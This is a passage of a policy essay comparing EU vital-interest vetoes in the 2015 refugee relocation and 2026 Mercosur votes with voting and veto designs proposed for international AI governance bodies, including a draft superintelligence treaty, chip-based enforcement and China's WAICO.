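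The Commission has more leverage over countries that have not yet joined. Under its proposals, future accession treaties could allow the Union to suspend a new member's vote in the Council for serious breaches of EU values during the first 15 years of membership. New members would also lose their veto over some steps in other candidates' membership talks, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes Internal Reforms For EU Enlargement*. Spieker (2026) objects in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union* that this would violate the equality of member states, because existing members would keep stronger protection against losing their votes.

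Candidates may accept these terms because they want to join. Existing members already have what they want from membership, and any one of them can refuse to give up its veto. Antena 3's *Ursula von der Leyen își dorește o Uniune mai mare* reports that at an enlargement forum in November, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was still urging governments to use the tools already in the treaties.

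## Outvoted on declared vital interests: refugee relocation in 2015 and Mercosur in 2026

The treaties contain no emergency brake for refugee relocation or trade policy. In September 2015 a majority in the Council outvoted four central and eastern European governments that rejected compulsory refugee quotas. In January 2026 a majority approved a trade agreement with Mercosur against the wishes of France, the country that had first demanded the veto. All the outvoted governments kept attending meetings, but some of those that lost in 2015 refused to carry out the decision.

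### The vote on relocating asylum seekers

Hundreds of thousands of people crossed the Mediterranean to Greece and Italy in 2015, many of them fleeing the war in Syria. EU rules generally made the country where asylum seekers first arrived responsible for their claims. On 9 September the Commission proposed that other members take in 120,000 of these asylum seekers, in addition to 40,000 covered by an earlier plan. The treaty let the Council adopt such emergency measures by qualified majority.

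The proposal would have moved 15,600 people out of Italy, 50,400 out of Greece and 54,000 out of Hungary. According to the Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU (2015), Hungary refused to take part as a country receiving help and so became one of the countries that had to take people in. The ministers kept the 54,000 places in reserve, in principle for Italy and Greece.

Hungary and Slovakia tried to move the relocation decision to the European Council, where the heads of government normally decide by consensus. According to *Not dead yet*, Robert Fico, the Slovak prime minister, argued that only a summit should decide how many people a country must accept. Without an emergency brake, the two governments could only request a summit, and the others went ahead without one.

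Jean Asselborn, Luxembourg's immigration minister, chaired the Council on 22 September. He said afterwards that several countries had rejected his compromise and asked for a vote. Agence Europe reported that the Presidency had felt obliged to force the matter. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2015) record that the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against the plan and Finland abstained. Poland had opposed the plan but voted for it, according to the BBC's *Migrant crisis* (2015).

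The opponents were too few to block the plan. Britain and Denmark had opt-outs from EU asylum law and Ireland had not yet joined the scheme, which left 25 states. The four opponents and Finland had about 12% of those states' population. With Poland they would have had about 21%, well short of the 35% they needed.

None of the four claimed a vital or very important interest in its statement for the minutes. The Czech government came closest to the French argument of 1966. It acknowledged that the treaty allowed a majority vote but said ministers should adopt major policy decisions by consensus, so that the decisions would be enforceable and people across the Union would accept them as legitimate. Finland objected only to making the shares compulsory. It was ready to take in its proposed share of about 2,400 people but wanted governments to agree on their numbers separately.

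*Not dead yet* suggests that the eastern members did not use the Luxembourg veto because they had joined the Union after the veto's heyday. They would also have found little support. The editorial names France, Britain, Denmark, Ireland, Spain and Greece as the states informally committed to backing such claims. Britain, Denmark and Ireland had no vote on relocation, Greece stood to benefit from it, and France had campaigned for it alongside Germany.

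### The court cases and the number of people relocated

Asselborn said that governments had accepted their figures "on a voluntary basis", but that no state had the right to reject a majority decision. Fico immediately declared that Slovakia would not accept the decision. The Czech Republic and Romania said they would comply, according to OSW (2015), a Warsaw research institute. In Hungary's referendum in October 2016, nearly all valid votes supported the government's refusal, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

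Slovakia and Hungary also asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision. They argued partly from the old rule that the Council can amend a Commission proposal only by unanimous vote. The ministers had changed the proposal by removing Hungary from the countries that would receive help, and four states had voted against the result. The Court dismissed the challenge in September 2017. It found that the commissioners at the meeting had approved the change on the Commission's behalf, so a qualified majority was enough. It also held that the heads of government could not alter the treaty's voting rules through summit conclusions.

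The relocation scheme expired that same month. Other countries eventually took in about 35,000 people from Greece and Italy, far short of the 160,000 that the two plans had together promised to move. *Not dead yet*, published in early 2017, was too harsh when it called the September 2015 decision "clinically dead right from its inception".

The outvoted states' defiance explains only a small part of this shortfall. Of the first 66,000 people, the four opponents were supposed to take about 6,200 and Poland about 5,100, so full compliance by all five would have covered only a sixth of the places. Spain, which had voted in favour, took in fewer than 1,500 of the more than 9,000 people it was supposed to take under the two plans. Many asylum seekers also did not qualify, because relocation was open only to nationalities whose claims usually succeeded. In 2016 the Council let governments use the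 54,000 reserve places to admit Syrians from Turkey instead.

Not every opponent defied the decision. Romania took in about 700 people. Slovakia took in 16, and the Commission did not sue it. The Czech Republic took in 12 and then stopped, while Hungary took in nobody. Poland had accepted the decision, but a new government came to power two months after the vote and rejected it, so Poland also took in nobody.

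The Commission sued these last three countries, and in April 2020 the Court ruled that they had broken EU law. They argued that they were protecting public order and internal security. The Court answered that a state could refuse a particular person it had good reason to consider dangerous, but could not use a general appeal to security to avoid the whole scheme. The judgment came two and a half years after the scheme ended, so it could not lead to any relocations. It also did not impose a fine, because the Commission would have had to bring a second case to seek one.

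The ministers allowed a state in exceptional circumstances to ask to postpone up to 30% of its share for a year, and the Commission would examine its reasons. Austria, which had voted for the plan, used this provision. It did not help Hungary, which rejected compulsory quotas altogether and would still have had to fill its quota later.

The majority therefore obtained a decision within two weeks of the Commission's proposal and, later, two court rulings that confirmed its authority. It is less clear how many extra people the vote helped relocate. Finland would have taken its share under a voluntary plan, and some of the larger supporters might have done the same. The binding decision probably mattered most in countries such as Romania, which disliked the quotas but did not want to break the law openly.

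### The Luxembourg veto returns to political debate

The relocation vote made some leaders more cautious. After a summit in Bratislava in September 2016, the Belgian prime minister, Charles Michel, said it was impossible to impose a decision on a leader who could not defend it in his own parliament. *Not dead yet* treats his remark as an echo of the Luxembourg veto and a lesson from the vote. It also reports that the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, seemed to retreat from compulsory relocation after the same summit.

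Another of the editorial's examples is a June 2016 ruling by the German Constitutional Court on the European Central Bank's plan to buy the bonds of governments in financial trouble. The court said that Germany's government had to resist EU measures that exceeded the Union's powers or violated Germany's constitutional identity, and it listed an appeal to the Luxembourg Compromise among the ways to do this. It was telling the government to consider using a veto that Germany had always opposed in principle, although Germany had used it over cereals in 1985. The editorial also cites David Cameron's failed attempt to stop Jean-Claude Juncker from becoming Commission president, but that was in 2014, so it cannot be a reaction to the refugee vote.

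These are statements about the veto, and no government blocked a decision in any of the three cases. The editorial's older examples are better evidence that the veto outlived the Single European Act. In 1999 Britain held up a directive giving artists a share of the price when their work was resold, and France and Britain supported Spain against a directive on air safety.

The editorial argues that the Union "simply cannot afford to outvote" a state that fundamentally opposes a decision and is politically unable or unwilling to carry it out. The Union can take such a state to court and ask for fines, but it cannot send in its own officials to enforce the decision. The relocation cases support this, though the Union has more financial leverage than the editorial suggests. In 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring another judgment on asylum, and the Commission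 deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. Orbán's government still did not change its asylum rules.

The Union later gave up compulsory relocation. In 2024 the Council adopted new asylum rules by majority, with Hungary and Poland opposed. Every state has to contribute under these rules, but it can choose between taking people in, paying money and providing other support. The governments had therefore kept majority voting on asylum but dropped the obligation that the losing side had refused to carry out. The Council of the EU's *Monthly Summary of Council Acts* (2026) lists the first annual "solidarity pool" for states' contributions, covering 2026.

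### The trade agreement with Mercosur

Michel's rule did not protect Emmanuel Macron, the French president. In November 2024 the National Assembly voted 484 to 70 against a trade agreement with the Mercosur countries of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, and the Senate rejected it the next day (MercoPress, 2024). Negotiations had begun in 1999. Ifri (2026), a French institute for international relations, notes that people often caricature the deal as "cows against cars". French farmers feared cheap imports produced under less demanding rules.

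France might have had a formal veto if the Commission had kept everything in one agreement. Trade policy alone needs only a qualified majority, but an agreement that also covers matters belonging to the member states normally needs the consent of every member state. The Commission therefore put the trade provisions into a separate interim agreement. Members of the Assemblée nationale complained that this deprived their government of its veto. National parliaments can still vote on the wider partnership agreement, but that vote cannot stop the interim one. In 1993, during the Blair House dispute, the Council had agreed to approve the final trade deal by consensus, but France got no such promise over Mercosur.

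France instead tried to block the Mercosur agreement by vote. A French Sénat report says that France and several other states had been looking for a blocking minority since December 2024. In December 2025 France asked for the signing to be postponed, according to Bloomberg's *France Seeks to Delay Mercosur Accord, Risking Deal's Collapse* (2025). Italy also wanted more time, and the signing was delayed until January 2026.

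The Commission used the delay to win over hesitant governments. It had already offered to limit tariff-free imports of sensitive products such as beef, poultry and honey. ABC Color's *UE apura el pacto con Mercosur* (2026) lists the other concessions:

- Under a compromise reached in December, the Commission would investigate if a Mercosur product cost at least 8% less than its European equivalent and imports rose by more than 8%. The Union could then restore tariffs temporarily.
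- Farmers would have access to about €45 billion from 2028, earlier than planned.
- The Commission would ban residues of three pesticides, after France suspended imports treated with these and two other substances.
- It would cut some tariffs on fertiliser ingredients and might exempt fertilisers from the Union's carbon charge on imports for a time.

Many of these concessions addressed French complaints, but they did not change France's vote. Macron announced on 8 January that France would vote against what he called "an agreement from another age", according to European Newsroom (2026). Italy voted in favour.

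### The vote of 9 January 2026

The member states' ambassadors discussed the agreement in Brussels and decided to use the written procedure instead of having ministers meet to vote. The Council of the EU's *EU-Mercosur Agreements* (2026) gave each government until five o'clock that afternoon to answer four questions by e-mail with yes, no or abstention. Under the Council's rules, the ambassadors normally have to agree unanimously to use this procedure for urgent business, so France apparently did not object. It could probably have insisted on a ministerial meeting, where it could have claimed a vital interest more publicly.

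Twenty-one governments voted in favour. Austria, France, Hungary, Ireland and Poland voted against and Belgium abstained, according to a diplomat and the Polish agriculture minister quoted in The Standard's *EU states back record South America trade accord after 25 years*.

The five opponents and Belgium had about 31% of the Union's population, roughly 16 million people too few to block the agreement. Adding either Italy, with 59 million, or the Netherlands, with 18 million, would have given them enough to block it. France was therefore much closer to winning than the four eastern states had been in 2015, and the concessions to Italy may have decided the outcome.

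Of France's traditional partners in defending the veto, Denmark, Spain and Greece voted for the agreement, and Britain had left the Union. Spain alone could have brought the opponents above 35%. Ireland voted with France, but it had its own beef farmers to protect. In its statement to the Council, Hungary also gave its own reasons, including competition for its farmers and the spread of genetically modified crops. The votes against the agreement therefore look like ordinary opposition rather than the solidarity that had rescued Germany in 1985.

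French politicians described agriculture as a vital interest. In a debate on Mercosur in the Assemblée nationale (2025), a speaker ranked food sovereignty among "nos intérêts vitaux". It is much less clear that the government invoked the Luxembourg Compromise. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) of the ambassadors' meeting mentions French statements but no request to postpone the vote or continue discussions until everyone agreed. The published summary of the Council's acts prints Hungary's statements but not France's, so France's may include a vital-interest claim, though any such claim did not prevent the vote.

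### After the vote

The two sides signed the agreements in Asunción on 17 January. Four days later the European Parliament voted by 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Court of Justice whether the agreements were compatible with the treaties (European Parliament, 2026). The resolution froze ratification. French members led the campaign for it, so French opponents came closer to stopping the agreements in Parliament than their government had in the Council.

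The freeze on the trade provisions was short-lived, as the Commission announced on 27 February that it would apply them provisionally. Macron called this "a bad surprise" and disrespectful to Parliament, according to Atlas News' *V056-FRANCIA MACRON REACCIONANDO A MERCOSUR* (2026). But the Council's decisions of 9 January had expressly covered provisional application as well as signing.

By September the agreement was being provisionally applied, and European farm groups were still opposing it, as Carmini (2026) reports in *MERCOSUR–Unión Europea*. In early December the South American governments were still negotiating how to divide the import quotas among themselves, according to People's Daily's *Países Mercosur impulsan flexibilización para alcanzar acuerdo sobre cuotas comerciales con UE* (2026).

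### Why neither defeat led to a boycott

| | Relocation, 2015 | Mercosur, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Against | Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia | Austria, France, Hungary, Ireland, Poland |
| Abstained | Finland | Belgium |
| Population not in favour | About 12% of the states taking part | About 31% |
| Formal vital-interest claim | None in the minutes | None in the published records |
| What opponents did next | Went to court; some refused to comply | Backed a referral to the Court through Parliament |
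| Result | About 35,000 relocated under the two plans | Provisional application |

A boycott would not have changed either result. When the Council decides by qualified majority, a government's absence has the same effect as a no vote. Where unanimity is still required, a government can attend and block decisions while bargaining over everything else. In 1965 France could stop new farm laws by staying away because many of them still needed every government's consent.

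De Gaulle also challenged majority voting itself, while the governments outvoted in 2015 and 2026 mostly objected to a particular use of it. Even the Czech government accepted that the vote on relocation was lawful. France objected so little to majority voting in general that in September 2026 it signed the letter calling for fewer vetoes in foreign policy.

The losing states also had a financial reason to stay. The four eastern countries received more from the EU budget than they paid in. France was the largest recipient of farm subsidies, and the governments were negotiating the budget for 2028–34. If France had walked out, the governments that had just outvoted it would have negotiated that budget without it.

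Hungary and Poland had an easier option than a boycott. They could refuse to take anyone in while staying in the Council, because their own officials had to approve each transfer and receive the people who came. France could not have kept Mercosur beef out so easily, because goods that clear customs in Rotterdam or Antwerp can travel on to France, and an importer could challenge a French refusal in a French court. France's ban on pesticide residues was a more promising way to resist, since it rested on health grounds and the Commission extended much of it to the whole Union.

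France may also have been less willing than Orbán's government to break EU law, so the type of decision may not fully explain the contrast. But the editorial's warning against outvoting a determined state applies much better to relocation than to trade. The majority needed Hungary's cooperation to house refugees there, but it could lower the Union's beef tariffs without France's approval.

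## Who could block decisions in proposed AI agencies

The two most detailed proposals for an international AI agency would not let the United States or China be outvoted on an issue it cares about deeply, as France was over Mercosur. One, a draft treaty, gives both countries a written veto. The other, a plan for enforcing rules through AI chips, is based on the expectation that major states would insist on a veto.

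### A draft treaty with an American and a Chinese veto

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want governments to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely.

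The treaty would limit the computation used to train AI models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low by recent standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which the treaty would have banned.

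An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would set policy, adopt the budget, approve challenge inspections, which investigate suspected violations, and appoint the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body. The technical body would do most of the daily work. It would track chips, monitor training runs, keep a list of permitted training methods and propose changes to the limits.

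| Decision | Procedure | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, budget, choice of Director-General | Consensus in the Executive Council | The United States or China |
| Decisions of the technical body | Valid unless a Council member vetoes them | The United States or China |
| Urgent changes to the limits | The Director-General acts alone for 30 days; the Council must then approve | The United States or China, at the latest after 30 days |
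| A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Either country's inspectors |

The United States and China could each use a veto alone and without giving a reason. The inspectors' power goes furthest, because it applies to individual projects anywhere in the coalition. If a French company wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to agree in writing. France would have no such power over American or Chinese projects. It might join the Executive Council later, but the inspection clause gives this power specifically to the United States and China, not to Council members in general.

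Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement mainly on the grounds that the United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement would work without both. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country's developers would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

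They also expect the two governments to have little trust in each other. Each would therefore keep gathering its own intelligence and check the other's compliance itself, and the treaty would transfer to common bodies only functions that must be central, such as setting the limits. The veto fits this approach because neither government would have to rely on the other's goodwill or on an international official's judgment.

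Their other reason for a small Council is that the coalition can change its rules faster as the technology develops if fewer governments have to agree. Under the draft, other governments could attend some of the Council's discussions by invitation, but only the members would decide.

With only two members, majority rule is the same as consensus because both must agree. The choice would matter once a third state joined. Under majority rule, the newcomer and China could outvote the United States. Under the draft's consensus rule, no member could be outvoted, but the newcomer would also have a veto, and each further member would make decisions harder to reach. Scher and colleagues don't say which states should join, but they expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other powerful countries to bargain over membership according to their strength.

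### What a veto would protect

A veto usually preserves the existing rule, which is a problem when the technology keeps improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP what had once taken nine times as much. To keep the same level of safety, the coalition would have to lower its limit to about a ninth. If China wanted to lower the limit and the United States did not, the old limit would stay in place and permit increasingly dangerous models every year.

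The draft has two partial answers. It restricts research into better training methods, which should slow this erosion if the restrictions work. The Director-General could also lower the limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. But the lower limit would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it, and the article on the coalition's organs leaves unclear whether the Director-General could impose it again.

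A Council member could apparently also use its veto to protect itself. The technical body may order a developer to pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities, but each Council member may veto its decisions, and those provisions don't stop a member from vetoing a pause on its own territory. If challenge inspections require consensus, as other Council decisions do, a member could also block an inspection of its own facilities. The other government would still have its own intelligence, and a veto would not make a prohibited training run legal. But the common institutions would have the least power over the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

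The smaller members would have the opposite complaint, because under the draft treaty every nation could join but only two would initially have a say in changing the rules. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies." Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he wanted every nation to have a seat at the table. Scher and colleagues expect the other nations to sign because of American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and, if necessary, economic sanctions. They acknowledge that the United States and China do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

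### Approvers whose signatures the chips require

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a different way to enforce common rules. Manufacturers would put a tamper-resistant processor alongside each advanced AI chip. This processor would check what the chip was doing and could refuse work that broke the rules. Governments would change the rules by issuing a software update, which the processor would accept only if it carried the required digital signatures.

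In the basic design, a small group of major states or blocs would act as *approvers*. Each would have to sign every update, so any of them could veto a change. The Council of Ministers overrode a veto on farm prices in 1982, but a majority of approvers could not do the same, because the chips would reject any update with a missing signature.

Aarne and Petrie like this design because it makes the rules hard to abuse. An update would pass only if every approver agreed that a risk justified it, so no group could use the rules to pursue its own political aims. But the approver most willing to take risks would in effect decide how cautious the system could be. A larger group would probably include someone even more willing to take risks, and would take longer to agree. Small states might see little reason to join, so Aarne and Petrie suggest letting them act together as one approver.

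A Luxembourg veto left the old rules in place, but a deadlock under this proposal could shut down AI chips. To make sure that everyone used the latest rules, each update would expire after a set time, perhaps three months, and a chip whose update had expired would stop working. An approver could therefore threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign any updates. It would have little to fear from a shutdown if it had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips.

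Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the old rules when they could not all agree on new ones. Choosing how many approvers should be needed is difficult. If one signature were enough, a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If a majority had to sign, two of three approvers could still refuse together and make demands of the third.

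Suppose the three approvers were the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states, and any two could extend the old rules. The United States could block any new rule, but it could not shut the system down, because the other two could extend the old rules without it. China and the smaller states could shut the system down together by refusing to sign, because the United States could not extend the rules alone.

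Some people might welcome a power to shut the whole system down. Aarne and Petrie raise the possibility that AI development should continue only with the consent of all major stakeholders, because it could threaten everyone's existence. A shutdown power seems more practical if research chips can be separated from the chips that hospitals, banks and power grids already depend on. Otherwise, a government that used it would cause enormous damage, possibly including to itself, so other governments might not believe a threat to use it.

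### Blocking a vote that needs *k* of *n*

The main alternative is a vote in which an update needs *k* of *n* votes. States could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think that even some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate for a vote. They say that a major state would want at least *n* − *k* votes so that it could block a new rule alone. It would actually need *n* − *k* + 1, because if it had only *n* − *k*, the others would still have the *k* votes needed to pass the rule.

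Suppose an agency has 20 votes, with six each for the United States and China and one each for eight smaller members, and an update needs 15 votes. Either the United States or China could block an update alone, because the other members would have only 14 votes. A state with five votes could not, because the others would have the 15 they needed.

| Members that vote against | Their votes | Votes left | Does the update pass? |
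|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 6 | 14 | No |
| China | 6 | 14 | No |
| Five smaller members | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Six smaller members | 6 | 14 | No |
| All eight smaller members | 8 | 12 | No |

The United States and China would each have a veto in practice, although the rules would not include one. France never had such a position in the Community of six. The two countries would still need the support of three smaller members to pass anything, so those members would have more influence than under the draft treaty.

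A veto of this kind could disappear as the agency grew. If ten more states joined with one vote each, there would be 30 votes. If the threshold stayed at three-quarters, an update would need 23 votes and eight could block it. The United States and China, with six votes each, would lose their vetoes unless they negotiated more votes. EU governments had a similar argument before the 1995 enlargement, and it led to the Ioannina compromise. A named approver would keep its veto however many states joined, because its signature would still be required.

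Aarne and Petrie expect major states to seek a blocking position because they see no clear way to guarantee that future rules will be neutral. A majority could write a rule that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, perhaps because of a political quarrel or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. The rule could look like an ordinary safety measure, which would make it hard to challenge.

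They also argue that letting a large majority overrule a single state could stop one country from becoming too powerful. States might accept this if they were unsure enough about which of them the majority would overrule. The United States and China seem unlikely to be persuaded, because both already know that they lead in AI, which makes them the most obvious targets for a majority that wants to share the technology or restrain its strongest developers.

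Aarne and Petrie consider three protections that might make majority voting easier to accept:

- A state that rejected an update could let its chips fall back on a permanent set of basic rules, which would allow computing on a small scale and perhaps most ordinary uses of AI.
- The original rules could forbid later ones that favoured or harmed particular states.
- Later updates could be allowed only to loosen the rules, so a majority could never impose new restrictions.

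None of these removes the difficulty. Major states would probably not accept basic rules that kept them out of advanced AI research indefinitely. Unfair treatment is hard to define precisely enough for a chip to detect it. Rules that can only be loosened would have to start out very strict, since the agency could not tighten them if it discovered a new danger. Like Article 100a(4) of the Single European Act, the fallback would let an outvoted state avoid the new rule, but the state would have to accept tighter limits on its computing.

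The vetoes in both of these proposals are formal, and no known proposal for an AI agency includes an informal veto modelled on the Luxembourg Compromise.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started an international AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026).

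The first signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) agreement included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* includes neither the United States nor any EU member. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported that China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it and that WAICO was still preparing for full operation.

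It is not clear how WAICO's members will take decisions, or whether China, which hosts the organisation, will have a veto or can be outvoted. Shortly before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposal with 14 other AI governance instruments and institutions. Each could earn up to five points, depending on whether it had published its charter, had its own secretariat and budget, and had settled how members vote and who belongs. WAICO scored one out of five, among the lowest, and they noted that nobody had yet defined who would pay or who would decide. The founding agreement may since have settled this, but Xinhua's account of the launch does not mention voting, and the ratification decision only approves the agreement.

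Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found that Chinese statements about WAICO emphasise national sovereignty, economic development and openness to every state. Western-led bodies more often require shared political values and concentrate on rights and safety. China's emphasis on sovereignty suggests that it is unlikely to let a majority restrict its own AI developers.

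China's membership of WAICO does not show whether it would accept being outvoted on a vital interest. According to EconoTimes, China's priorities for the organisation are cooperation and helping countries in the Global South develop their AI capabilities. China could lose a vote on a training programme for officials in Zambia without much harm to its interests. It would have far more at stake in an agency that could forbid a Chinese company to train its next model.

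### The American position

The United States under President Donald Trump has been leaving international organisations, but Trump has also created a body of his own, the Board of Peace, which began as a way to end the war in Gaza and expanded to other conflicts. The board has nothing to do with AI, but its charter is useful evidence of the terms on which his government will accept majority voting.

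Republic World's *What is Trump's 'Board of Peace' And How Will It Be Governed?* describes a board on which each member state has one vote and decisions need a majority of those present and voting. Decisions also need the approval of the chairman, Trump, so he could block a proposal that 19 of 20 voting states supported. He also approves the agenda, decides which states to invite and may break a tie.

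The chairman holds this veto, so for now it belongs to Trump personally rather than to the United States as a member. In practice, his government can take part in majority votes without risk of being overruled. An AI agency with a single chairman could not give both leading powers such a veto. The agency would have to give each of them its own, as in the draft treaty, and China would be unlikely to join a body in which only the American president could reject decisions.

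The American and Chinese governments also announced a bilateral dialogue on AI in September 2026. Talks between two governments don't require a voting rule, since neither can be bound without its agreement. But they leave out every other country, including those whose companies might continue if American and Chinese companies stopped.

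## Whether a vital-interest veto could bring the United States and China into an AI agency

No AI agency has tried an informal veto, so the case for one rests on European experience and a few economic models of how states vote.

In the earlier example of an agency with 20 votes, the United States and China have six each and eight smaller members have one each. If a new rule needed 14 votes instead of 15, neither power could block it alone, but either could block it with the help of one smaller member, since seven votes against would leave only 13 in favor. France was in much the same position in the Community of six. With an informal veto, either power could count on finding that one member whenever it declared a vital interest.

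### The case for an informal veto

The agency's treaty would still provide for majority voting. Members could vote on routine matters from the start, such as the form of an incident report, and on more sensitive ones later, without amending the treaty. The Council of Ministers had begun to vote more often well before the Single European Act. A veto written into the treaty is harder to remove, because the state that holds it has to agree.

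An informal veto would also be harder to use than a written one, because the objecting state has to persuade at least one other government to withhold its vote, perhaps on a rule that government wants. Britain found in 1982 that too few of its partners would do this to protect an interest unrelated to the decision.

The political scientist Randall Stone gives a more general reason to expect such arrangements in *Controlling Institutions*. A state with good alternatives outside an organisation cannot credibly promise to follow rules that hurt it on issues it cares about intensely. Organisations therefore develop informal procedures that accommodate powerful members to keep them taking part. But a power that abuses these privileges makes the organisation less legitimate, and so less useful to that power. Stone thinks this happened to the International Monetary Fund, which followed American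 preferences so closely that it lost much of its legitimacy in developing countries. The United Nations Security Council had the opposite problem, because the United States sidelined it when the Council did not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

International organisations often depart from their written voting rules. Stone (2013) points out that many never vote, or almost always decide unanimously. But his main case is the International Monetary Fund, where one country had far more influence than any other. An AI agency would have two rival powers as its leading members, and each might see an exception for the other as proof that the agency was biased.

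### When a hesitant state would join

A simple formula shows how much protection a state would need. Let *B* be the benefit it expects from membership, *p* the chance that a majority will want to outvote it on a vital matter, and *L* its loss if that happens. Let *q* be the chance that the other members honour its vital-interest claim. The state joins if:

*B* − *p*(1 − *q*)*L* > 0

Suppose *B* = 10, *p* = 0.2 and *L* = 100. Without a veto, *q* is zero and the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20, twice the benefit, so the state stays out. With an informal veto, it joins if 10 − 20(1 − *q*) is above zero. This requires *q* to exceed 0.5, so the others must be more likely than not to respect its claim.

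These numbers are invented, and the answer changes a great deal with them.

| Situation | *B* | *p* | *L* | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 0.2 | 100 | *q* above 0.5 |
| The state needs the agency more | 25 | 0.2 | 100 | None |
| It is rarely in the minority | 10 | 0.05 | 100 | None |
| It could lose far more | 10 | 0.2 | 1,000 | *q* above 0.95 |

An informal veto would be decisive only for a moderately worried state. The United States and China might be moderately worried if the agency set reporting standards or technical tests. If the agency could halt their most advanced training runs, they would be closer to the last row. Even if the other members honoured nine out of ten veto claims, the expected loss in that row would be 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20, still twice the benefit. A government in that position would probably insist on a written veto.

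The formula does not account for withdrawal. A state that could leave after losing a vote would risk less by joining, and so would need less protection. But its rival would then have less reason to rely on the agency.

### France was already a member

France needed the common farm policy and could not get it by staying away, so in terms of the formula it had a large *B*. The United States and China would be deciding whether to enter an organisation that does not exist, and neither has a group waiting for its decisions as French farmers waited for the Community's.

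The two powers also have a new dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed this and said the two governments would also set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Chris McGuire, a former American National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks these limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder for both.

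Britain, Ireland and Denmark are a better precedent than France because they joined in 1973, when the veto was well established, and the British government relied on it. Hesitant states can therefore be willing to join an organisation whose veto is only an informal practice. But by 1973 ministers had avoided outvoting one another for seven years, while a new agency would have no such record.

An AI agency could try to show, over several years and on less dangerous subjects, that its members respected vital-interest claims. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious AI incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The agency could begin with questions like these. They would be a weak test, though, because a government might give way over a reporting form but refuse to do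 so over a limit on training.

### An unwritten promise and the legislature

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. If a president told them that the other members would probably not outvote the country on anything vital, the president would have trouble answering a senator who asked where the treaty said so. British ministers faced the same question over the Single European Act and did not convince their critics in the House of Lords, although Britain ratified the Act.

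China's leaders would have less to fear from their own legislature, but they would struggle to trust a promise from governments that might change at the next election, some of them American allies.

A state can answer this objection by recording its own understanding without asking the others to accept it. France did so in the second clause of the 1966 text, and five governments did the same in the minutes in 1983. The US Senate often attaches understandings and declarations to its approval of a treaty. Such a statement would give senators a text to cite and give the other members notice of what the United States expected, without obliging those members to accept it.

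The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets a member request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Yet the law Congress passed to implement the convention allows the American president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Congress thus gave the president something like a vital-interest veto that the other members had never agreed to. It might do the same with an AI agency if the agency's treaty offered too little protection for vital interests.

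### Inspections, secrecy and short deadlines

The European Community could continue its other work while ministers argued over a vital-interest claim, but in an AI agency such claims would most likely concern the agency's main task. If the United States said that inspecting its largest training runs would endanger its security, the 1982 requirement of a direct link between the interest and the decision would not stop it, because the link would be very close. Each blocked inspection would also give China a reason to refuse inspections of its own training runs.

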